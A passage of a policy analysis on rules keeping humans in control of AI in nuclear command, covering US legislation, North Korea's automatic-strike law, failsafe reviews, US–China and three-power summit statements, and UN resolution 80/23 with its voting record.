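A rule about informing the leader would work better if it described what people must be able to do. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) proposes that decision-makers always be able to check an AI's conclusions against independent sources, that several algorithms be trained on different data, and that the warning system still work when the AI is switched off. An engineer could test these requirements, unlike "human in the loop". The independent check is probably the most valuable, because a shared AI can make two independent sensors appear to agree when neither has detected anything.

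### Policy and prohibition in American law

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 is the only one of the American texts discussed here that Congress has enacted. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has a copy titled *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. In the first of its two parts, Congress says that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and communications if the armed forces take particular care. The second part states the policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, which it lists as keeping the weapons working, checking messages from commanders, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions.

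The part about checking messages is useful because American crews can check the codes in a launch order but not who sent it. But the section contains no ban, penalty or duty to report to Congress, and it does not require a human role in informing the president. The encyclopedia article's claim that Congress enacted the "same language" as the 2022 pledge is therefore wrong. The advocacy group that helped develop the section reads it as allowing AI in early warning, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

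A stricter bill had already failed. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), reproduced by AGORA, would have barred federal spending on using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for a launch. Autonomous weapons are those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The bill defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets, and over the time, location and manner of use.

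The bill's spending ban would have been a real prohibition, because federal officials who knowingly violate such a ban can face criminal penalties. The definition might also have covered authority given to a machine in advance, because a president who set the conditions for a launch but left the timing to software would not have controlled the time of use. The bill would not have applied to programs that only warn or advise, because they do not attack anything. The Senate version never left committee and died in January 2025, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2023).

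Several senators tried again in 2026. Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes this as a ban on AI authorising launches, but a court or a Pentagon lawyer might distinguish authorising a launch from executing it. Adam Schiff's bill would write into law an existing Pentagon restriction on removing humans from decisions about nuclear use.

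Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closest to covering warning and advice. It would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons and require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence" uses of AI. The draft text (U.S. Senate, 2026) classes any use in nuclear command, control and communications as high-consequence, along with decision support in time-sensitive operations. Requiring approval is weaker than a ban, but it may suit these uses better, since a good warning program could prevent false alarms as well as cause them.

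A narrower proposal had the best chance of becoming law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence authorisation act for 2027 that would ban the use of AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the language came largely from a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft omits Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting, but it would set up a record of system failures and near misses involving military AI, which might help officials find a fault before it caused a serious alarm.

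Disputes over the rest of the bill then delayed the ban. In July, a vote to open debate in the full Senate failed with 50 in favor and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), because ending debate on such a motion takes 60 votes. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes, and the main disagreements were over military spending and Iran.

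In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The ban was broader than the Senate's draft, and officials had to obey it, but it was not a law, so a later president could withdraw it by signing another document. Repealing a law takes another act of Congress. Even with a law in place, a president might argue that Congress cannot tell the commander-in-chief how to fight a war. Congress would have a stronger case for refusing to fund an automatic launch system than for trying to stop a president from using one that already existed.

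Congress can also check on the armed forces in ways that foreign governments cannot. Its auditors investigated NORAD's computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and some of its members and staff can see classified material. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Congress can oversee commitments that are not legally binding as well. In China, Russia and North Korea, no legislature or auditor is independent enough of the leadership to do this.

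### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea's parliament passed its law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. The law gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, sole power over nuclear weapons. But if a hostile attack endangers the command system, the forces are to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The targets include the enemy's command and the place the attack came from.

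In North Korea's law, "automatically" may mean that officers must carry out the plan without waiting for another order, rather than that a computer launches the missiles. The law does not mention sensors or software, and it provides for a command body, appointed by Kim Jong Un, to assist him from the decision to its execution. In April 2024 state media reported a drill of a nuclear management system called "Nuclear Trigger", in which personnel followed procedures for switching their units to a nuclear counterattack after an alarm.

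A machine-run version is possible but would be hard to build well. North Korea has no known missile-warning satellites, so it could not easily detect an attack before the missiles came within radar range. It could more easily build a simple system that reacted to explosions or to the loss of contact with headquarters. Kim might prefer such a system because officers who can launch without him could also disobey him. There is no public evidence that he has built one.

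North Korea's law also serves to deter attacks on Kim Jong Un, whether or not any machine exists to launch the missiles. South Korea has openly planned since 2016 to strike the North's leaders if the North uses nuclear weapons, and Kim may fear that it would strike sooner. His enemies gain less by killing him if that sets off the missiles. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system relied on the same logic, but North Korea, unlike the Soviet Union, made its plan public.

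Even if only people carry out the strike, the North Korean law sets a much lower threshold than Perimeter did. The Soviet system required nuclear explosions, but under the law a conventional attack that endangers the command system is enough. A commander who lost contact with Pyongyang during a tense military exercise might conclude that an attack had begun, when the cause was a cyberattack or a broken cable. Another article allows nuclear use if North Korea judges that an attack on its leaders or nuclear command is approaching. That decision would depend on a forecast, and the law does not restrict who or what may produce it.

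North Korea could still claim that it keeps humans in control, because Kim approves the plan in advance. Other countries would have little basis to object unless a treaty required a person to authorise each strike after the attack had occurred.

### Failsafe reviews

A government can search its own nuclear forces for ways it could lose control of them, rather than promise in general terms to keep control. In the defence authorisation act for 2022, Congress required the Pentagon to arrange an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, their command system and the missile-warning network. Supporters call this a failsafe review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation co-founded by former senator Sam Nunn, has urged the other nuclear-armed states to carry out their own.

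In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked a panel led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to look for ways to reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental nuclear use. The panel finished its work in 1992. In 1994 the Pentagon decided that all American nuclear weapon systems, including those on submarines, would have coded controls by 1997.

Such a review starts with a possible accident, such as a launch on a false warning, and lists the failures that could lead to it. The reviewers then check whether an independent safeguard would stop each failure, and recommend a remedy where none would. For the false alarm of November 1979, they would have asked how test data could reach the live display. The answer might have persuaded the Air Force to pay for the separate test computer that NORAD had already requested.

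Reviewers of a system that uses AI would need to know whether officers can still see the data from each sensor, who can alter the model, and what happens if the model fails during an attack. They could feed the model false data to test whether officers notice. They would have to repeat the review after major updates, since a new version can make different mistakes.

This approach doesn't depend on how anyone defines a human in the loop. It can also cover false warnings and bad advice, which most of the proposed bans leave out. A government can hold a review without other countries taking part, and can announce it without revealing the weaknesses it found. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the review was thorough, and the armed forces can ignore recommendations that cost too much or slow down a launch. For instance, a review that found a danger in launching on warning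 would have conflicted with a policy that successive administrations have chosen to keep.

### Lin's case for self-imposed limits

Lin argues that governments should concentrate on national rules like these, because they are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements with each other. Satellites could see the silos and submarines that earlier treaties limited, but AI development happens indoors and is mostly civilian. An inspector would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise what the code was for. Each side would also have to give up capabilities it might find useful, without knowing whether the other side had done the same.

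His argument depends on distinguishing the danger posed by a rival's AI from the danger posed by a country's own. A rival might combine AI with better sensors to find submarines, which would make a surprise attack more attractive. A country cannot prevent that by limiting its own use of AI. But it can keep an unreliable program out of its own warning system, and it benefits from doing so whatever its rival does.

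Lin suggests six signs that a use of AI is less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies already use AI for something similar.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- There are known correct answers to compare it with.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- There is a way to limit the damage if it fails.

The more of these a use has, the more sense it makes, though he does not combine them into a score. Predicting when a missile part will wear out does well on nearly all of them. Choosing targets in advance does well at least on time for review, but choosing them during an attack does not.

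The list gives different results for the two systems that matter most for a mistaken first strike. A failure in a program that combines warning data would have grave consequences, and there is little time to review its output. But its designers can keep the separate sensor displays and test the program against past false alarms. A program that predicts whether an opponent intends to attack is harder to justify. Lin warns against using AI to judge intent, because there is no clear right answer to test it against. The KGB's model had this problem, since its score could fall for years without anyone being able to show that it measured the danger of an attack.

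Lin would leave some uses of AI unrestricted. It could help identify people entering a nuclear site, or flag signs that someone with access to the weapons has become unreliable so that a person can follow up. He also points out that the rest of a country's nuclear posture affects how much harm AI can do. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles, but says that without them it would have less reason to launch on warning, and a false alarm would be less dangerous.

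The main objection to national rules is that a government can reverse its own limits and its rivals have no reason to trust them. Schelling's model shows why trust matters. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 0.8 to each side, so each should hold back only while the chance of being attacked is below 20 per cent. In a severe crisis, one country's faulty systems create a 25 per cent chance that it will attack by mistake. It then repairs them, which reduces the chance to 5 per cent. Both sides can hold back if the rival knows this, but if the rival still believes the figure is 25 per cent, it will attack, and the first country has reason to strike before it does.

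A national rule still matters in the many less extreme situations. It prevents a country's own machines from launching by mistake, even if nobody abroad believes the rule is followed, and such a mistake could start a war that neither side feared. So the objection shows that self-imposed limits are incomplete, but it is no reason to wait for a treaty before adopting them. One country's limits can also lead another to adopt its own, as in 1991, when Gorbachev answered Bush's cuts in nuclear readiness with cuts of his own. Other countries could see some of those changes, but they could not see a rule about software.

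Writing in early 2025, Lin found it discouraging that President Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Trump administration nevertheless kept the human in the loop in its 2026 report, which is some evidence that the American pledge can survive a change of party. But a government has little reason to drop the pledge in peacetime. It would be tempted to do so in a crisis, if its leaders thought they might be killed before they could give an order.

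How quickly a country could abandon a rule reserving the launch decision for humans depends on its existing equipment as well as the legal text. If the armed forces had already installed an automatic system and kept it switched off, a president could reverse the policy within minutes. If only people connected the warning computers to the launch crews, engineers would first have to build an automatic link.

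## The US–China statements of 2024 and 2026 and the three-power summit

A country can keep humans in charge of its own nuclear launches without promising its rivals that it will continue to do so. The United States and China came closer to a shared promise on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Xi hosted Presidents Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. A joint limit on AI in nuclear command was reportedly on the draft agenda, but the three leaders' declaration does not mention AI.

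### The Lima sentence

The White House announced in one sentence that Biden and Xi had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). A second sentence called for carefully considering the risks of military AI in general and developing it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting echoed the point about nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

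China had never said this before. American officials had spent months trying to overcome China's resistance to nuclear arms talks of any kind. Official talks resumed in November 2023 but soon stalled, and a senior American official publicly complained about China's lack of response. In May 2024 the two governments held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva, but apparently did not discuss nuclear decisions.

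Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the agreement was an important first step by two nuclear powers towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Biden had two months left in office and wanted to keep relations stable until Trump took over.

Biden and Xi affirmed a "need" for human control but did not promise that their countries would maintain it. Their sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, so it applies to any machine, even one as simple as the Soviet Union's Perimeter.

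However, the sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the United States accepted a narrower text with China than its own pledge. The narrower wording may have made agreement easier, since neither government had to discuss how its warning or command systems work. Like most of the national pledges, the text also leaves open whether a leader may give a machine launch authority in advance.

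### From Lima to Shenzhen

The two countries did little more together on AI for the next year and a half, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. They resumed cooperation in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments.

Trump and Xi added two practical measures when Xi visited Washington that September: a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The White House also promised another round of the AI dialogue by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on the memorandum in a one-page statement with few details, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI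 safety channel*. Trump made clear that he did not intend to slow American AI development or share much of it with China.

During the same visit, Trump urged Xi to join arms control negotiations with Russia, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired in February.

In the weeks before the Shenzhen summit, officials from the three countries looked for subjects their leaders might agree on. The Bulgarian news site Fakti, relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, described a possible joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear arsenals. The officials were focusing on command systems and rules against automated decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia was reportedly cautious about formal restrictions because they could limit its military freedom. This is second-hand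 reporting about a draft, and the governments had then confirmed only that they were discussing a meeting.

Russia's reported caution would make sense if it still relies on Perimeter, which a ban on automated execution could rule out.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, and Putin joined them later that day for a meeting of about 90 minutes. The public evidence about AI comes from sources that do not match: remarks by American officials after the trip, a Chinese account of the meeting between Trump and Xi, and the three leaders' joint declaration.

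Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the most far-reaching version. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

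One of Bessent's two formulas covers any military decision, and the other covers only major operations. Both require less than the Lima sentence, because a human who is "involved" need not be in control. An officer who merely starts a program is involved in what follows. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

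In another way, Bessent's version would improve on the Lima sentence, because it covers conventional operations. Lin fears that an AI attack on satellites could set off a nuclear war. The Lima sentence does not apply to such an attack, but a rule about major military operations might, if both countries regarded an attack on a few satellites as major.

Trump was less definite at a press conference on the same day as Bessent's interview. He said of himself and Xi that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

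The Chinese written account is even more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military or nuclear uses. The White House had not yet released its own account when Xinhua published this one, as Kang noted in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement that Bessent described.

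Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on things they leave out of the communiqué. But without a written text, Beijing or the next American president could later describe the understanding differently.

Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the three-power declaration, which is short. The first three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from bodies such as the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. None of the four points mentions AI, early warning or nuclear command. The White House's version, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads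 of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), lists the countries in a different order. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) identified this as the main difference between the published versions.

The table compares these statements with the ones from Lima and Washington.

| Statement | Form | Nuclear weapons? | AI? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
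| Lima, November 2024 | Written, by both governments | Yes | In a separate sentence | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| AI channel, September 2026 | Written, by both governments | No | Yes | Communication about AI incidents |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Spoken, by one American official | Not by name | Yes | A human "involved" in major military operations |
| Chinese account of the Trump–Xi meeting, November 2026 | Written, by China | No | Yes | AI always under human control |
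| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | Written, by all three governments | Yes | No | A dialogue on nuclear risks |

None of the 2026 texts in the table connects AI with nuclear weapons, and Russia has joined only the one that omits AI.

If the reports about the draft agenda were right, the public record does not show the reason for the omission. Russia may have objected. Trump, who told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government would oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI, may have preferred to deal with Xi alone. Or the officials may have run out of time and kept the sentence that all three governments had already accepted.

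### What a statement by leaders can do

In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared for the first time that a nuclear war cannot be won. Two years later they agreed on a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and a treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991. The news outlet Mint credits the declaration with helping to create the diplomatic conditions for both treaties.

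The same sentence had much less effect in January 2022, when the five powers adopted it and renewed their detargeting pledge in the *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, published by the UK government. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and New START later expired without a replacement. Reagan and Gorbachev probably achieved more because they wanted treaties and had officials negotiating them. The 2022 statement was also more specific than the 2026 Shenzhen declaration, which contains neither the detargeting pledge nor the five governments' affirmation that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war.

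A leaders' statement is most useful as a public standard. After Lima, a Chinese or American general who proposed automatic launch would have had to explain why the country's leader had been wrong. Diplomats from other countries can also quote the Lima sentence. Trump and Xi did not repeat it in the Shenzhen texts, but the standard has outlasted Biden's presidency. China included human control over weapons in its arms control white paper a year after Lima, and the United States kept a human in the loop in its policy under Trump.

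Such a statement should reassure a rival only if a government with something to hide would be less likely to make it. Suppose that American analysts see a 20 per cent chance that a country is secretly building an automatic launch system. If a government with such a project would make the statement as readily as one without, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. If it would make the statement only half as often, the estimate should fall to about 11 per cent. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a promise that is easy to make and that nobody can check provides little information. A refusal may provide more. If Russia did resist a rule on AI in nuclear command, that is a better clue to its plans than another general endorsement of human control would have been.

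Leaders can also give their officials permission to negotiate, since officials are unlikely to discuss something as sensitive as nuclear command with a rival unless their leader has raised it first. Sullivan described Lima as a first step, which fits this purpose, but the two governments barely followed up before 2026. The Shenzhen declaration gives officials from three countries a mandate to talk about nuclear risks, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said they would stay in contact at working level, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But the declaration sets no date for the dialogue, and Putin acknowledged that it had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

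The AI incident channel agreed in September could do more than any of these declarations to keep a false warning from starting a war. If an American warning program falsely reported a Chinese attack and bombers took off in response, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing what had happened. The 1971 accidents agreement does not clearly require Washington to tell Moscow about such an error. The channel's usefulness depends on what officials decide counts as an incident. Duty officers would also need to be able to use it within minutes, so a channel between technology ministries that opened only in office hours would not help in a missile alarm.

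In Shenzhen, Xi proposed similar measures for all three countries, including regular high-level exchanges and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. He warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into a major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The declaration did not establish any such mechanism.

These statements are also weak because they set no duration. A country that wants to leave a treaty usually has to give notice, which warns the other parties. A president can abandon the Lima sentence by never mentioning it again, and other governments might take years to be sure the policy had changed.

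They also leave human control undefined. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Liao argued that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

### Why China refuses limits on its arsenal

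China's main argument against three-way arms control is that its arsenal is much smaller. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had 620 nuclear warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. In CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy*, Wu Xinbo, dean of international studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave the usual Chinese position that the United States and Russia should make substantial cuts first and that China cannot make any unless they do. The day after Trump's press conference was reported, the state newspaper Global Times still called three-way negotiations at this stage "neither fair nor realistic" in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

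The sizes of the three arsenals make a formula for limiting them hard to find. Freezing all three would leave the United States with about eight warheads for every Chinese one. Setting equal totals at China's present level would require the United States and Russia to give up nearly nine tenths of their warheads. Extending New START's limit of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads to China would let it more than double its arsenal. Yet American officials want a treaty because they expect China to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade.

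A small arsenal is also easier to destroy in a surprise attack. If each country lost nine-tenths of its warheads, the United States would have about 500 left to retaliate with and China about 60. Missile defences would then have far fewer Chinese warheads to stop. In a joint statement with Russia in May 2025, China condemned Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, and argued that limits on offensive and defensive weapons belong together, according to ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025). A government that expects better American defences has reason to keep building warheads, though the statement does not use this to justify refusing limits on them. The Soviet Union had a similar worry, and the 1986 Reykjavik summit failed because of a dispute over Reagan's missile defence programme.

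The fairness argument is a good one against equal percentage cuts or a freeze. It is weaker against a ceiling somewhat above China's current arsenal, because the ceiling would not restrict China at first. It is no reason to refuse measures that do not limit numbers, such as advance notice of missile tests.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* offers a historical explanation for China's distrust of arms control. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. Within nine months, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have had no comparable crisis with the United States. This may explain why Beijing has been slow, but the September 2026 agreements on crisis communication and AI incidents suggest that governments can sometimes reach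 agreements without a near-disaster.

### Are rules on AI easier for China to accept?

Wu also suggested that talks could cover keeping AI from gaining control over nuclear weapons, although he ruled out cuts to China's arsenal for now. Daniel Salisbury of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, likewise told CNA that reducing risks was a more realistic start than reducing arsenals, and he named AI as one possible subject for talks.

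A rule on AI arguably suits China better than a limit on warhead numbers. A ban on machines deciding to launch applies equally to a country with 600 warheads and one with 5,000, so China would not have to accept a permanent disadvantage or wait for the others to disarm. It would not have to reveal where its weapons are. The rule would also fit what China's leaders already say. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, includes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's statement to the World Economic Forum in 2025 that China was ready to discuss robust international rules. The best evidence is that Xi accepted the sentence on human control at Lima while talks on nuclear arms were stalled.

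The Council on Foreign Relations warns, however, that Beijing would regard any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, and so view it with suspicion. Trump gave it more reason for suspicion when he said that "whoever wins SI wins". According to Global Times, Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological lead. The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* reported that new American restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

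This objection is strong against limits on how capable Chinese AI can become, but weaker against a ban on one use, because China could obey the ban and still build the best models in the world. As far as is known, Xi gave up nothing in Lima that he wanted, and a leader with supreme command of the armed forces has little reason to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

But this is also why agreement on the launch decision came fairly easily, and it may not extend to the use of AI for warning and advice. China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, and the Pentagon expects China to keep many more of its weapons at high readiness by 2030. A rule requiring people to check a machine's warning against separate sensor data would affect systems that China is still building, and discussing the rule would reveal something about how those systems work.

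AI is harder to separate from arsenal limits than the case for starting with AI implies. A government that fears it could lose most of its warheads in a surprise attack has a strong incentive to launch on warning, and to rely on whatever machine gives the earliest warning. Larger American forces and better missile defences would increase China's incentive to do so. Without any limits on arsenals, Beijing can still promise that a human will always make the launch decision, but it would find it much harder to promise that the human will have time to question the machine's warning.

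## The 2025 UN resolution and the treaty conferences of 2026

A nuclear war that began with a machine's mistake would also kill people in countries that have no nuclear weapons and take no part in talks between the United States, China and Russia. Since 2024, some of these countries have tried to get human control of nuclear weapons written into international texts that any government can support. Their main success is a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by a large majority, although none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Two treaty conferences dealt with nuclear weapons in 2026. The first ended without an agreement, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the second.

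### The Seoul Blueprint

The earliest of these texts came from a series of summits on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action", a list of legally non-binding principles. Most concern the use of AI in conventional forces. One passage, on nuclear weapons, repeats the broad formula that the United States, Britain and France had used in 2022.

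About 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint, including nuclear-armed states such as the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. It covers warning and advice as well as the launch decision. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the text, and the organisers had not invited Russia, so the Blueprint gives the United States no assurance about either country.

The series has since lost some of its backing. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China declined. The American refusal was probably due more to the Trump administration's dislike of international rules on AI than to its views on nuclear weapons, since the United States restated its nuclear pledge three months later. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique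 et IA militaire*.

### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico began consultations on a UN text in July 2025 and presented a draft that October to the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament before the General Assembly votes. The Mexican delegate promised that the resolution would need no budget and create no new process, according to the United Nations' transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted it with Mexico, and ten more countries became sponsors later. None of these sponsors has nuclear weapons, though other countries have tested them in Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

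The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23. Its preamble warns that AI could weaken human control, distort the information leaders rely on and leave them less time to act. The preamble's sixth paragraph adds the technical faults of AI systems, including malfunctions, break-ins, automation bias and hallucinations, which are false outputs that a system presents as fact. It warns that any of these could lead to accidental or unintended use of nuclear weapons. The drafters were evidently thinking about false warnings and bad advice as well as a machine that launches weapons by itself.

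The preamble also quotes the promise China and the United States made in Lima and the broader one made by Britain and France. The Assembly urges other governments to make similar declarations.

In the first of four numbered paragraphs, the Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until the world has eliminated them. This is wider than the Lima sentence because it applies to the systems and not just to the final decision. It plainly rules out software that launches weapons on its own. It probably also covers the computers that carry warnings to a leader, but it does not mention early warning, so a government could argue that its satellites and radars are not included. The resolution does not define "control" or "oversight". An officer who watches a machine and can stop it exercises oversight,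 so the strength of the demand depends largely on what "control" requires beyond that.

In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies on the subject. These should affirm that systems containing AI will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The policies should also put this principle into practice, and governments should voluntarily tell other countries how they have done so, as far as national security allows.

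The phrase "autonomously initiate" leaves the same gap as most national pledges, because a leader could still switch on a system like Perimeter in advance. The paragraph also might not address every state with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that tested a nuclear device before 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. If the paragraph uses this definition, the Assembly did not ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything, although its demand for human control is not limited to nuclear-weapon States.

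The third paragraph stresses the need to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament bodies and at meetings of treaty members. Only the fourth paragraph commits anyone to a definite next step, by placing the subject on the Assembly's agenda for another debate in 2026.

The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states about their weapons. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which all voted against the resolution, can each veto them, as can China. The text also sets no deadline and assigns nobody to check compliance. Its effect depends on whether governments follow it and on what others do if they refuse.

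### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Some delegations asked for separate votes on two paragraphs, one in the preamble about AI's technical faults and one about the next agenda. The table shows how the nuclear-armed states voted, as officially recorded in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

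| State | AI's technical faults (94–8–47) | Next year's agenda (101–7–43) | Whole resolution (115–8–44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
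| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained |

Argentina and Burundi cast the other two votes against the whole text. The full Assembly adopted it a month later by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic joined the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, call it unsurprising that every nuclear-armed state opposed the text or abstained.

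Most of America's allies abstained in committee rather than vote with Washington, including Japan, South Korea and the 29 NATO members other than the United States, Britain and France. Australia, which also relies on American nuclear protection, voted in favour. South Korea voted against the paragraph on AI's faults, although it had hosted the summit that produced the Blueprint a year earlier. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the resolution but voted to keep the subject on the agenda.

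In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial for a disarmament campaign's newsletter, Bjertén and Varella (2025) call the resolution an important step and see grave danger in nuclear-armed states opposing it or abstaining. The danger may be real, but the vote is poor evidence of it, because how a country voted doesn't show how likely it is to automate its nuclear forces. Britain and France have published some of the broadest promises of human control, yet they voted the same way as North Korea, whose law provides for an automatic strike. China, whose promise to the United States covers only the launch decision, abstained.

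### Why governments that promise human control did not vote for it

The United States, Britain and France jointly explained their votes in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated their commitment to human control.

This objection has some merit. The preamble mentions only one kind of benefit, the use of AI to support disarmament and reduce risk, and does not mention software that might filter out false alarms. But a missing sentence about benefits is a weak reason to reject a demand that the three countries say they already meet. Australia made the same complaint about balance but voted for the resolution because it thought the text sent an important signal about human control and openness.

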